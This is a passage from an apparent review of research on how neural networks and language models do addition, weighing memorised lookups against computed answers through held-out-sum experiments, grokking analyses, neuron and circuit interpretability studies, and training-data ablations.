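In the one partial repeat of the experiment, Barron and White retrained all four networks with weight decay of 0.1 and no dropout, because the original runs had differed in regularisation. In those runs, the three small networks had no weight decay, while the largest had weight decay of 0.1 and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. After retraining, the smallest network again got 40 of 40 and the others 0 of 40. This rules out regularisation as the explanation, but not the learning rate,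 which sets the size of each adjustment during training. The largest network's learning rate was a thousand times lower than that of the others in both sets of runs.

The 40 attempts also provide less evidence than 40 independent tests would. They are ten samples of the same four answers, and all four problems use the same two digits. The experiment does not show whether the same networks would have failed on 3 + 4 or 6 + 8.

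The training and validation data were also identical. Researchers normally keep validation data separate so that they can tell when a network has started to memorise, and here the validation loss could not show that. The overlap did not leak the answers, however, because the problems with 5 and 7 were in neither set.

How Barron and White chose which scores to report is a bigger worry. The regular test included the held-out problems, and they report each network's best combined score from about 120 such tests. The smallest network reached 100% at several points in training but did not stay there, and someone without the held-out answers could not have known which version to keep. They also found its size through a search, and they do not say whether a network had to pass the held-out problems to count as having learned arithmetic.

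Picking the best score can only make a network look better, so it casts doubt on the smallest network's success but not on the larger networks' failure to reach 100% in about 120 chances each.

### Whether the larger networks could have grokked

To check for grokking, Barron and White trained the largest network on the arithmetic for 1.5 million steps. It still got 0 of 40, and they concluded that memorisation had become a stable end point. But they had cut the learning rate to 0.000001. Weight decay acts in proportion to the learning rate, so at a strength of 0.1 it shrank the weights by one part in ten million at each step, and by at most 14% over the whole run.

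Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, give a formula for how long small networks take to go from memorising to generalising under AdamW, the training algorithm that NanoGPT uses:

*delay ≈ ln(V_mem / V\*) / (2κηλ)*

Here *V* is the sum of the squared weights, measured when the network has memorised its data (*V_mem*) and when it generalises (*V\**). The learning rate is *η*, the weight decay is *λ*, and *κ* is a measured constant between about 0.18 and 0.37, depending on the network's design. In their main example, *V* eventually fell to about 4% of its value at memorisation. With Barron and White's settings, even halving *V* would take between 9 and 20 million steps. The formula comes from modular arithmetic and a few other artificial tasks, so it may be quite inaccurate here, but the long run looks far too short to test for grokking.

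By the same calculation, the regularisation control is better evidence for storage than the run of 1.5 million steps. In the control runs, the two middle networks started with a learning rate of 0.01 and had weight decay of 0.1, so weight decay was initially 10,000 times stronger per step than in the long run. At that rate *V* could fall to 4% in roughly 4,000 to 9,000 steps. The learning rate dropped later in training, but 30,000 steps should still have been enough. Both networks nevertheless failed on every held-out problem.

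In the original runs, the same two networks had no weight decay. Truong and colleagues found that none of six networks grokked when they removed weight decay or froze the size of the weights just after memorisation, while all three networks that they left alone did. This agrees with what Nanda and colleagues saw. However, *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular addition and subtraction without weight decay, while the weights grew throughout training. Weight decay therefore usually helps, but its absence does not prove that a network could not have grokked.

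Even with good settings, a training run can stop too early. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) held the overall size of a network's weights fixed during training. Their networks grokked at every size from 15% below the usual value to 15% above it, but the time needed grew about 19-fold across that range. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) reports that held-out accuracy rises slowly over tens of thousands of steps when the training data contains few different integers. Barron and White's data contained only ten different integers, so 30,000 steps may also have been too few for that reason.

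### Capital cities and larger numbers

When the networks trained on the capitals alone, the smallest got 8.2% of them right and the other three got all of them right. When they trained on the mixture, no network got any of the problems with 5 and 7 right. Barron and White infer that having to memorise facts suppresses generalisation.

The results support a weaker conclusion than that. The three larger networks had already failed when trained without the capitals. The smallest, when trained on the mixture, got only about a third of all the addition problems right. It had not learned its training sums, so its failure on 5 + 7 is not surprising. None of the four networks was both able to do the held-out sums and large enough to learn the capitals as well.

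Huang and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which memorising more clearly interfered with learning the rule. They mixed modular addition with subtraction problems that had random answers, and their networks failed on held-out additions until they were about 1,570 times larger than addition alone required. In Barron and White's experiment, extra size either had no effect or made results worse, even though their largest network was thousands of times bigger than their smallest. Their much smaller table could explain the difference, as could the low learning rate of their largest network.

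A single network can also both store answers and compute them. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained networks on reasoning tasks in which some of the answers were wrong. The networks memorised the wrong answers, but their earlier layers still computed the correct ones, which were then overwritten with the memorised ones.

Barron and White also tested their smallest network on problems with numbers up to 19, leaving out those with two single-digit numbers. It got 0% of the additions and 4.75% of the subtractions right. They describe its success on 5 + 7 as narrow extrapolation within the range of its training data. The network had not learned a general procedure for adding.

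This failure doesn't mean that the network stored its single-digit sums, because no problem in its training data had a two-digit number before the equals sign. To answer 12 + 15, it would have to treat the 1 and the 2 as one number, with the 1 standing for ten. The toy model behind the parallelogram theory computes 5 + 7, but it would also fail on 12 + 15 because it would have no embedding for 12. Nor is the network too small, since networks with 62 weights can add ten-digit numbers.

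### A table with random answers

Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, offer evidence against the storage view. They trained a transformer with 701,000 weights to add numbers from 0 to 127, each written in binary as seven 0s and 1s. The network trained on three quarters of the 16,384 possible sums. In fewer than 50 epochs (passes through the training data), it got almost all of both the training sums and the held-out sums right, with no delay between the two.

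Maltoni and Ferrara then kept the questions and replaced every answer with eight random binary digits, so the network could learn only by memorising. After about 1,000 passes it gave the right answer to 87.8% of its training questions, but it made no progress on the held-out ones. They conclude that memorising is much harder for the network than adding, and that it must therefore have found some way to compute the original sums.

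This is convincing for their own network. It learned 12,288 real answers at least 20 times faster than random ones, when it should have needed about as long if it had stored both in the same way. The held-out sums are further evidence. About three quarters of them had their reversed pair in the training data, which might have revealed the answer, but the network also got nearly all of the remaining 1,000 or so right.

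A network might still store a small table. The random answers in the control come to about 98,000 bits, roughly 118 times as much as the answers in Barron and White's training data. Networks memorise much faster when the data fills less of their capacity, so the slow memorisation in the control is only weak evidence against a network storing a table of 100 sums.

Networks can memorise sums faster than they learn to generalise, even when there are thousands of sums. Huang and colleagues' networks learned 2,000 to 4,000 modular sums within a few passes through the training data, and those that generalised did so only long afterwards. The difference from binary addition may be due to how the numbers are written. In binary, every sum gives the network practice with the same two digits and with carrying. In Huang and colleagues' task, each number has its own symbol, so training on a sum with 58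 doesn't directly help the network with 59. A single-digit addition table is more like their task, because 5 and 7 are separate symbols with no digits in common.

Random answers are also harder to store than real ones. Maltoni and Ferrara attributed the slow progress to the possibility that two almost identical questions could have completely different answers. Real sums are far more regular. In binary, for example, any number ending in 1 plus any number ending in 0 gives an answer ending in 1. A network could store that one association and reuse it for half of all the sums in the table. With a modest number of such associations, it would learn real addition much faster than random answers and get held-out sums right, while still relying on stored information.

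## The view that models combine partial rules and reused lookups

Researchers have found stored associations of this kind in large language models that learned to add from ordinary text. This work led to the view that a model adds by combining many partial patterns, rather than by using a table of whole sums or one general method. Each pattern covers a large group of sums and makes certain answers a little more likely. The model usually gives the correct answer because the patterns together make it more likely than any other number.

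Suppose three patterns apply to 36 + 59, and each adds one point to every answer that fits it:

| Pattern | 85 | 94 | 95 | 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is between 90 and 99 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Even plus odd gives an odd answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 gives an answer ending in 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

This example is invented, and real models combine far more patterns, with different strengths. But all three patterns in the example also apply to 26 + 69 and 46 + 49, so a model could learn them without training on 36 + 59.

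### Neurons that respond to patterns

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for such patterns in Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3. These models treat a number such as 226 as a single token with its own embedding, so nothing in the input shows that it ends in 6. A model has to learn that from how the number is used in text.

They looked for the parts that matter using activation patching, which, like Dalton's test of carries, replaces some of the model's internal activity with activity from another problem. For example, they could run 226 − 68 with one component's activity taken from 21 + 17. If 158 then becomes less likely, or 38 more likely, that component matters to the answer. A few attention components carried information about the numbers and the operation to the equals sign. At that position, MLPs in the second half of the network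 did most of the remaining computation.

They then repeated the test on single neurons. In Llama 3 8B, the 200 most important neurons in each of these later layers, about 1.5% of each layer, were enough to get arithmetic right with the others held at their average activity. Each neuron affects the scores of the possible answers, which the model then turns into probabilities:

*a neuron's effect on an answer's score = its activity on this problem × how strongly it favours that answer*

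The effects of all the neurons add up, so a correct answer can come from many small pushes.

When Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers in the problem, many plots showed recognisable patterns. One neuron was most active in subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of those answers. Others responded to a remainder after division (for instance, when the first number was even), to particular digits, or to two equal numbers. Neurons that responded to only one of the two numbers often passed information to later layers instead of directly raising an answer's score.

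A program matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one pattern. It counted a match if the problems that most activated a neuron overlapped by more than 60% with the problems that fitted the pattern. Nikankin and colleagues chose the list of patterns themselves and acknowledge that it reflects what people find easy to recognise.

### Switching the patterns off

Nikankin and colleagues used two ablation experiments to test whether the model needed these neurons. In one, they switched off every neuron that matched a given pattern. Accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and generally fell less on other problems. The model still solved most of the problems that fitted the pattern because each one also fits several other patterns, and the neurons for those still favoured the right answer. Some of the switched-off neurons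 had also not responded to every problem that fitted their pattern, so switching them off made no difference there.

In the other experiment, the researchers took a single problem, picked out the patterns that fitted it, and switched off the neurons that matched those patterns best. This did much more damage than switching off the same number of neurons from patterns that didn't fit. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero. However, those neurons also respond to other problems, so switching them off doesn't remove just one addition fact.

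The same neurons help explain mistakes. On average, the problems Llama 3 8B got wrong matched the patterns of more neurons than the problems it got right, but the total support from these neurons for the correct answer was slightly lower.

Pythia's developers published copies of the model saved during training, so Nikankin and colleagues could follow how the patterns developed. The final set of patterns built up gradually, and switching off the neurons that matched them reduced accuracy at every stage the team examined. They found no sign of an earlier method that the patterns had replaced, such as the memorisation that came first in Nanda and colleagues' small networks. But they started with the earliest saved copy that was good at arithmetic, from step 23,000 of 143,000, so Pythia could have memorised some sums before then.

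The study also provides little evidence about 5 + 7 itself. Its Llama problems used numbers up to 1,000, and few, if any, would have involved two single-digit numbers. A model could use patterns for 226 + 68 and still have a stored answer for a sum as common as 5 + 7.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59, using a method described in *Circuit Tracing*. Single neurons can be hard to interpret, so they built a replacement model, in which the MLPs are replaced by a component that approximates them and is easier to interpret. They then worked out which parts of this component, called features, contributed to an answer and which earlier features had activated them. To see what each feature did, they plotted its activity for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

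They found two paths that ran in parallel:

- One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 57 led to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and this led to a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other path worked out the last digit exactly. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activated a lookup feature for that pair of endings, which led to a feature for sums ending in 5.

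The number ending in 5 that is closest to the estimate of 92 is 95. The estimate can be fairly rough, because anything less than 5 away from the true answer picks out the right number once the last digit is known. The size estimate determines the tens digit, whereas the method taught in schools carries the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15 to the tens column.

By the definitions used earlier, 95 would be a computed answer if the same two paths also worked for sums the model had never trained on. Even so, one of the steps is memorised, and the Anthropic researchers compare it to the single-digit addition table that many people know by heart.

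When asked how it had got 95, Claude described the school method, including carrying the 1, but the tracing showed the same features at work as before. Asking a model how it adds is therefore not a reliable way to choose between the views.

### A lookup that works without a plus sign

The lookup for 6 and 9 was also active in text that does not look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where one measurement had started at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the likely end time was minute 45. It was also active in academic references, such as one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. The last two digits come from the same sum, 36 + 59.

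In the *Polymer* example, the researchers replaced the lookup for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the lookup supplies the last digit, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. This is stronger evidence than finding that a feature is active at the right moment.

The model can also use a lookup for a step in a longer calculation. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards answering 9, but they also activated features that used the 9 in the multiplication, and the model answered 27.

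The tracing relies on a replacement model that only approximates the original, and it does not explain how attention selects earlier tokens. It also covers only a few examples. The interventions support the role of the last-digit lookup in these cases, but they can't show that Claude adds every pair of numbers this way.

### One set of neurons for several tasks

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a replacement model is not always necessary. They traced the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on another of Anthropic's examples, a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They picked out 23 neurons, which fell into groups that matched the steps the Anthropic researchers had found in Claude. They also found groups of neurons for the intermediate steps of addition.

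*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of addition neurons. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model added 6 and 8 to get 14, then converted 14 to February, instead of going round a circle of twelve months. When the researchers took the internal activity for the sum from "6 + 8 =" and put it into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Activity from the August question, put into an unrelated addition problem, made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114.

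Sometimes the model got the sum right and the month wrong. For 63% of the month questions it answered incorrectly, such as twenty months after October, the same test produced the correct sum (here 30).

Feucht and colleagues traced much of this addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP. They searched separately for neurons that mattered for months, weekdays, hours and plain addition. All but one of the neurons they found for the first three were also among the 28 for addition.

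| Neurons switched off in layer 18 | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| The 28 addition neurons | 24% |
| All except the 28 | 86% |

The other layers and the attention in layer 18 were working normally in both tests, so these figures do not mean that 28 neurons do all the adding. Most of the drop to 86% came from sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the search missed some neurons that help with size.

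Several of the 28 neurons are counterparts of Claude's last-digit features. One responds the same way to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June and seventeen hours after 16:00, all of which add a number ending in 7 to one ending in 6.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, reached a similar result without looking specifically for addition. They ran the same Llama model on ten million pieces of text and searched for neurons that repeatedly mattered together. They found that one group of eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 was necessary and sufficient, within those layers, for a range of addition prompts. One example prompt describes 43 active cases, 40 of them at the border, and ends just before the number of remaining cases. The model continued with "three", but with the group switched off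 it continued with "four".

### Symbols, words and code

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether three Llama models could apply a pattern learned from sums like "36 + 59 = 95" to other formats, such as word problems. They gave the models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and short word problems, searched for the important neurons in each format separately, and kept those that were important in all three. Switching off only these shared neurons sharply reduced the models' support for the correct answer, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect.

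They also looked at sums that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. They copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats use one shared set of neurons, and that failures come from how active those neurons are. The overlap between the lists and the effect of switching the shared neurons off are better evidence for this than the repair is. In the repair, they copied activity from a successful run into a failed one, at the last position in the later layers. The successful run may already have worked out the answer by that point, so copying its activity could have given the failed run a finished answer without repairing its calculation.

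Shared neurons also don't always behave the same way in every format. Only 53.9% of the shared addition neurons in Llama-3-8B matched exactly the same kinds of pattern in all three formats. But a neuron can match several kinds, so its lists for two formats can differ and still overlap. The average overlap between two formats was 0.83, where 1 means identical lists.

Sharing is less direct when a sum is given as an image. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma4-12B the same problems as text and as images. They found the part of the model's internal activity that controlled the answer in one format and tried to use it to control the answer in the other. This recovered only 53.2% of the effect. After they rotated and rescaled the activity to fit the second format, it recovered 91.4%. The model seems to arrange numbers similarly for both formats,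 but in different directions.

### Numbers on a helix

Other researchers describe the same models in terms that are closer to the rotation method in small networks. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that each number's internal representation lies approximately on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. As the numbers increase, the representation moves along a line and also goes round several circles. One circle repeats every 2 numbers, and the others repeat every 5, 10 and 100. The position of a number *a* depends on nine values, which are *a* itself and, for each repeat length *T*:

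*cos(2πa / T) and sin(2πa / T)*

Researchers call these Fourier features, after the mathematical method of describing a pattern as a sum of waves. As in the small networks, adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Circle repeats every | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Combined angle | What it shows about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
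| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95, or 95 plus or minus a multiple of 100 |

The last circle would be enough if the angles were exact, but neighbouring answers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The circle that repeats every 2 helps because it puts neighbouring answers on opposite sides. When Feucht and colleagues switched off two neurons, out of their 28, that distinguish odd answers from even ones, the model gave more probability to numbers next to the right answer.

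To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's internal activity with the helix's nine-value approximation of the activity for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the correct answer about 86% as much as the real activity did. They also found that attention copies the helices of both numbers to the last position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn that helix into an answer.

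The researchers could not find how the MLPs build the new helix, which is the step that performs the addition. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identity from Nanda and colleagues' work, but they could not isolate the calculation, and they accept that it could be one of several methods the models use. The models' accuracy is also evidence against a clean algorithm. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right and Pythia 77.2%, although Llama got 98%. Noisy angles could produce such errors, and so could patterns that do not always respond when they should.

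### Where the two accounts agree

The two accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to even answers fits a circle that repeats every 2, and one that responds to answers ending in 5 fits a circle that repeats every 10. A neuron's response to a range such as 150 to 180 can be part of a much slower wave. Nikankin and colleagues argue that Fourier features are only part of a larger set of patterns, while Feucht and colleagues sorted the 28 neurons they studied into groups by how often the neurons' activity repeats. In each group, several neurons had effects in different directions, which combined to give the correct angle.

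Neither account is certain to apply to other models. Juan and colleagues chose the 11 directions in Gemma4-12B that best fitted Fourier features. Changing only these recovered 23% of the full effect on the answer, compared with 84% in Llama3.1-8B. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, while the Llama models produce answers such as 95 as a single token. Gemma still appears to work out the whole number early. When two answers had the same first digit, swapping part of the internal activity left that digit unchanged and changed the second to match the other answer in 77.6% of cases.

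### What a missing sum or a missing pattern should do

The accounts agree that removing a single sum, such as 36 + 59, should do no harm. A model that never trains on 36 + 59 or 59 + 36 can still learn the last-digit lookup from sums such as 16 + 29 and 76 + 9. Of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, 200 combine a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9, so 198 would remain. The model can learn the size estimate from nearby sums such as 35 + 60.

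Removing all 200 sums should have a different effect if the model relies on a lookup for that pair of endings. The model would still train on 98% of the table, including many numbers that end in 6 or 9 and many answers that end in 5, but no example would show that the two endings together give a 5. The size estimate should still work, so the model's wrong answers should be close to the right one but have the wrong last digit, such as 93 or 96 instead of 95. A second model trained without 200 randomly chosen sums should not have this gap.

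If the model adds angles, it should still get the 200 removed sums right, because it can learn the angles of 36 and 59, and how to add them, from the rest of the table.

A model with smaller lookups might also get the removed sum right. Feucht and colleagues found neurons whose activity repeats every 2 and every 5 numbers, and a number's remainders when divided by 2 and by 5 are enough to determine its last digit. An even number plus an odd number is odd, which a model could learn from thousands of other sums. Numbers ending in 6 leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, and numbers ending in 9 leave a remainder of 4, so their sum is a multiple of 5. The model could learn that from sums with the endings 1 and 4, 1 and 9, or 6 and 4. The answer is therefore an odd multiple of 5, so it must end in 5.

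Success on the missing pattern would therefore not show that a model adds angles. A stricter test would also remove the sums with those three other pairs of endings, bringing the total removed to 800 of the 10,000. The lookup for remainders would then have a gap too, which a model could still fill if it had a general way of adding angles.

Nobody appears to have tested either prediction directly. The evidence for these patterns comes from models whose training data already contained such sums. Switching a lookup off shows that a trained model uses it, but not whether the model would have learned another way to compute the answer if those sums had been missing from its training data.

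Barron and White's experiment comes closest to testing this view, though they did not design it for this purpose. Because their problems used only single digits, removing 5 + 7 and 7 + 5 removed the whole last-digit pattern. The three larger networks' failure is therefore equally consistent with stored last-digit lookups and stored whole sums. It does count against smaller lookups in those networks, because they could still have learned the remainder from sums such as 5 + 2 and 0 + 7. If the training data had also included 15 + 7 and 25 + 47, the last-digit view would predict success, while the storage view would still predict failure.

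The test would be much harder with a model trained on ordinary text. Deleting every written sum of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 would still leave the reference to volume 36 of *Polymer*, the table of measurement times and any other text where the next number depends on the same lookup.

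## How much can be left out of training before a sum fails

Researchers can avoid hidden copies by writing all the sums themselves and training a network only on those. They can then remove more and more, from a single sum to every use of a digit. If the network stores whole sums, it should fail on a sum as soon as that sum is removed. If it computes its answers, it should start to fail only when the training data no longer contains something the computation needs.

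### Removing single sums

In large addition tables, leaving one sum out of training does no harm. Lee and colleagues trained NanoGPT on 10,000 sums of numbers with up to three digits, about 1% of the million possible sums, and tested it on sums outside the training data. When the network wrote its answers in the usual order, it got 92.65% right on average. When it wrote them with the last digit first (594 for 128 + 367 = 495), it got 99.87% right. For very few of the test sums did the training data include even the same two numbers in the opposite order, so the network cannot have been looking up whole sums.

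A reversed pair also helps less than one might expect. Lee and colleagues tested a network that wrote the digits of its answers in the usual order. They gave it 9,900 sums, each with the two numbers both ways round. It got both versions right in 8,700 cases, both wrong in 164, and only one right in the remaining 1,036, about one in ten. The toy model behind the parallelogram theory could never get only one right, because it treats the two versions as a single item.

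In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) further trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million weights, on a random 70% of the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The model got all of the other 30% right. For about 900 of those held-out sums, the same sum with its numbers swapped would also have been missing from the training data.

### Removing a block of neighbouring sums

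GPT-2 did much worse when the missing sums were all in one block of the table. Hu and colleagues removed the 441 sums in which both numbers were between 40 and 60, only 4.4% of the table. The retrained model still got sums near the edge of the block right, but it failed on those in the middle. Removing a smaller block, with both numbers between 45 and 55, caused no failures.

This result is hard to reconcile with the view that the remaining sums determine the missing one. Matrix completion would fill the larger block easily, since each affected row still has 79 known cells. The training data therefore contained enough information, and more sums than in the random test, but the model still failed. Hu and colleagues call this case-based reasoning, meaning the model relies on similar sums from its training data and fails when none are close enough.

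The block test can also be run on modular addition, which networks can learn to do by rotation. Five small transformers were trained to add on a clock with 59 places, with a block covering 8% of the table removed. They failed on parts of that block, although a random 80% of the table is enough for perfect accuracy under the same settings. A complete rotation method would work for every pair of numbers, so these networks had learned either an incomplete version of it or something else.

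When Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write out the addition column by column before giving its answer, the model failed on different sums. It now got 42 + 43 right, but it failed on every sum in the removed block that needed the step 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, such as 47 + 48. The block contained every sum of two numbers in the forties, so that step never appeared in the tens column during training. The model could not have learned it from the ones column either, because nothing carries into the ones column. The tens column of 42 + 43 needs only 4 + 4, which appears in the ones column of other sums.

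A larger model made a similar mistake without writing out any steps. Hu and colleagues trained the Llama-2-7B design from scratch on addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, and again removed a block. The network mostly failed when both numbers had three digits and began with 4. It answered 500 for 400 + 400, which is 800 in base 9, and 501 for 400 + 401. Only the first digit was wrong. This happened because the block contained every sum of two such numbers, so the training data had no example of 4 + 4 in the first column, although it had plenty in the other two. This fits the view that models combine partial rules, with the rule for one column failing while the others still work.

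Pretraining on ordinary text makes the gap smaller. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on base-9 addition, leaving out a block that covered 18.5% of the table, it got 97.5% of the sampled sums in the block right, compared with nearly 100% after a random split. A pretrained Llama-2-7B showed no clear gap. But the gap came back when the researchers replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I. Pretraining had helped with familiar digits but had not taught the model to work out the rules of addition in any notation.

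### Removing every sum with a certain number

Lee and colleagues went further and excluded 100, 200 or 500 randomly chosen three-digit numbers from the training data, leaving out every sum that contained any of them. The table shows how well the networks then did on sums with an excluded number.

| Numbers excluded | Share of possible sums affected | Right, usual order | Right, reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
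| 100 | 19% | 94.43% | 99.87% |
| 200 | 36% | 95.25% | 99.88% |
| 500 | 75% | 94.39% | 100% |

Even when half of the numbers were left out of training, the networks did as well as those trained on all of them.

This is because NanoGPT reads one character at a time. It reads 357 as a 3, a 5 and a 7, and even if 357 is left out, the training data still has a 3 in the hundreds column of 312, a 5 in the tens column of 852 and a 7 in the ones column of 127. To write an answer in reverse, the network needs only two digits and a carry for each column, which gives 200 possible combinations. The 10,000 training sums are only 1% of all possible sums, but they contain nearly 29,000 column steps, enough to cover nearly all the combinations and repeat most of them many times.

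Writing the answer in the usual order, first digit first, is harder because the first digit can depend on the last digits of the numbers being added. For example, 499 + 500 is 999, but 499 + 501 is 1000. Lee and colleagues prove that any method that uses this order must have access to every digit of both numbers before it starts.

Matrix completion cannot recover an excluded number such as 357, because its row would have no known cells. Assuming that the table has low rank doesn't help, since filling the empty row with a copy of the row for 12 would still leave the table with rank 2. The toy model behind the parallelogram theory would also fail. The networks succeeded because they had access to the number's individual digits.

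However, when Lee and colleagues left out all sums of a particular length, the networks did poorly on that length, even though their training included the same column steps in shorter and longer sums. The researchers concluded that the networks had learned a mapping limited to the lengths in their training data. The networks had done more than memorise sums, but they had not learned a flexible method of addition.

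### Removing a digit from one column

A harder test is to remove a digit from one column. Lee and colleagues trained some networks on sums in which neither number had a 5 in the ones column, and others on sums without a 5 in the tens or hundreds column. They tested each network on sums with a 5 in that column. They published one set of results in a 2023 preprint and another in the 2024 conference version, which gives averages and spreads.

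| Column without a 5 | Usual order, 2023 | Reverse, 2023 | Usual order, 2024 | Reverse, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 76.7% | 66% | 81.8% ± 7.0 | 90.3% ± 6.6 |
| Tens | 78.5% | 94.2% | 83.9% ± 3.5 | 91.4% ± 6.1 |
| Hundreds | 83.45% | 85.45% | 85.9% ± 2.5 | 94.5% ± 2.0 |

Networks that wrote in reverse got at least 99.8% of the same kinds of sum right when no digit was excluded, so the missing digit did cause errors. Lee and colleagues suggest that the ones column matters most because it has no incoming carry, which makes what a network learns there easier to use in the other columns. The 66% in the preprint seems to support this, but in the later results, which are the better guide, the difference between the ones and tens columns is far smaller than the spread.

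The training data in this experiment had no 5 in the ones column, so it could not contain 5 + 7 = 12 or any longer sum with 5 + 7 in its last column. It could still contain sums such as 152 + 371, which adds 5 and 7 in the tens column. If the networks had learned a separate lookup for each column, they should have failed on almost every sum with a 5 in the ones column. They got about 90% of these sums right when they wrote in reverse, so they must have applied much of what they had learned about 5 in other columns to the ones column.

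### Removing a digit everywhere

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake tested whether a model that had never calculated with zero could work out what it means. Their 10,000 training problems added and subtracted two to four single digits, such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. None used 0 as one of the numbers or had 0 as its whole answer. A 0 could still appear at the end of answers such as 10 and 20, so the models learned when to write a 0 but not what happens when they add 0 to a number.

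The researchers also had to keep arithmetic out of the pretraining text. They started with OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and changed most numbers into words. They then dropped any document that still contained symbols such as + or =, apart from common dates and times. This left 45.1% of the documents. A model could still learn from the remaining number words, in phrases such as "one hundred percent".

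The researchers compared four models: a small transformer with 800,000 weights and three with 124 million. One of the larger models had no pretraining, one was pretrained on the filtered text and one on unfiltered text. After 50,000 steps of arithmetic training, none could do problems with zero in any of five runs. Two pretrained models with about a billion weights, Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B, also failed. The researchers had given these two models new tokens for the digits and symbols so that they could not use what they already knew about "0".

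This failure is not evidence that the models stored separate answers, because even a model that computes its answers could learn very little about adding 0 from the remaining problems. In the addition table, the row and column for 0 would both be empty.

The model pretrained on filtered text got more than 60% of the zero problems right when 64 of its 10,000 training examples contained zero, and more than 90% with 1,024. On average, it needed 48.5% fewer of these examples than a model without pretraining to do equally well (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 55.9%). The filtered text contained no written sums, so this benefit came from the language itself, perhaps including its number words.

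### Why some digits are easier to lose

Zeng and colleagues repeated the test with each of the other digits, using the model pretrained on filtered text. In base 10, 4, 5 and 6 were the easiest to hold out, while 0, 1 and 9 were the hardest. In base 8, where the highest digit is 7, the model did best with 4 and 5 and worst with 0, 1 and 7. The highest digit was hard in both bases, even though 7 was easier in base 10.

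Zeng and colleagues suggest that the model interpolates, working out an unfamiliar digit from the digits on either side of it. A 5 has close neighbours on both sides, but 0 and 9 have them on only one. To check this, they compared the embedding of each held-out digit with those of the other digits. The middle digits had more near neighbours than 0 and 9 did, as the hypothesis predicts. This is only a correlation, and the researchers call it initial evidence.

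The mistakes also fit the hypothesis. In one run without 7, 88.6% of the wrong answers to problems containing a 7 would have been right if the 7 had been a 6, such as answering 11 to 5 + 7. A model that makes this mistake has placed 7 near its correct position on the number line, but not exactly there.

Accuracy on some held-out digits rose during the first 5,000 steps and then fell. Zeng and colleagues think the model's early imprecision sometimes cancelled out its mistake about the missing digit, and that this stopped happening as the model became more precise on everything else. Something similar could have happened in Barron and White's network with 5,260 weights, which briefly got a couple of the held-out additions right and then got them wrong again.

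Interpolation between written digits cannot fully explain how networks add. Maltoni and Ferrara chose binary addition partly because such interpolation doesn't work there. The numbers 63 and 64 are neighbours, but in seven binary digits they are 0111111 and 1000000, which differ in every position. Maltoni and Ferrara's network still succeeded on sums left out of its training data. They propose that it turns the digits into an internal value, calculates with that value and turns the result back into digits. Neighbouring numbers could then be close together inside the network even when their written digits are completely different.

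### Repeating the same experiment many times

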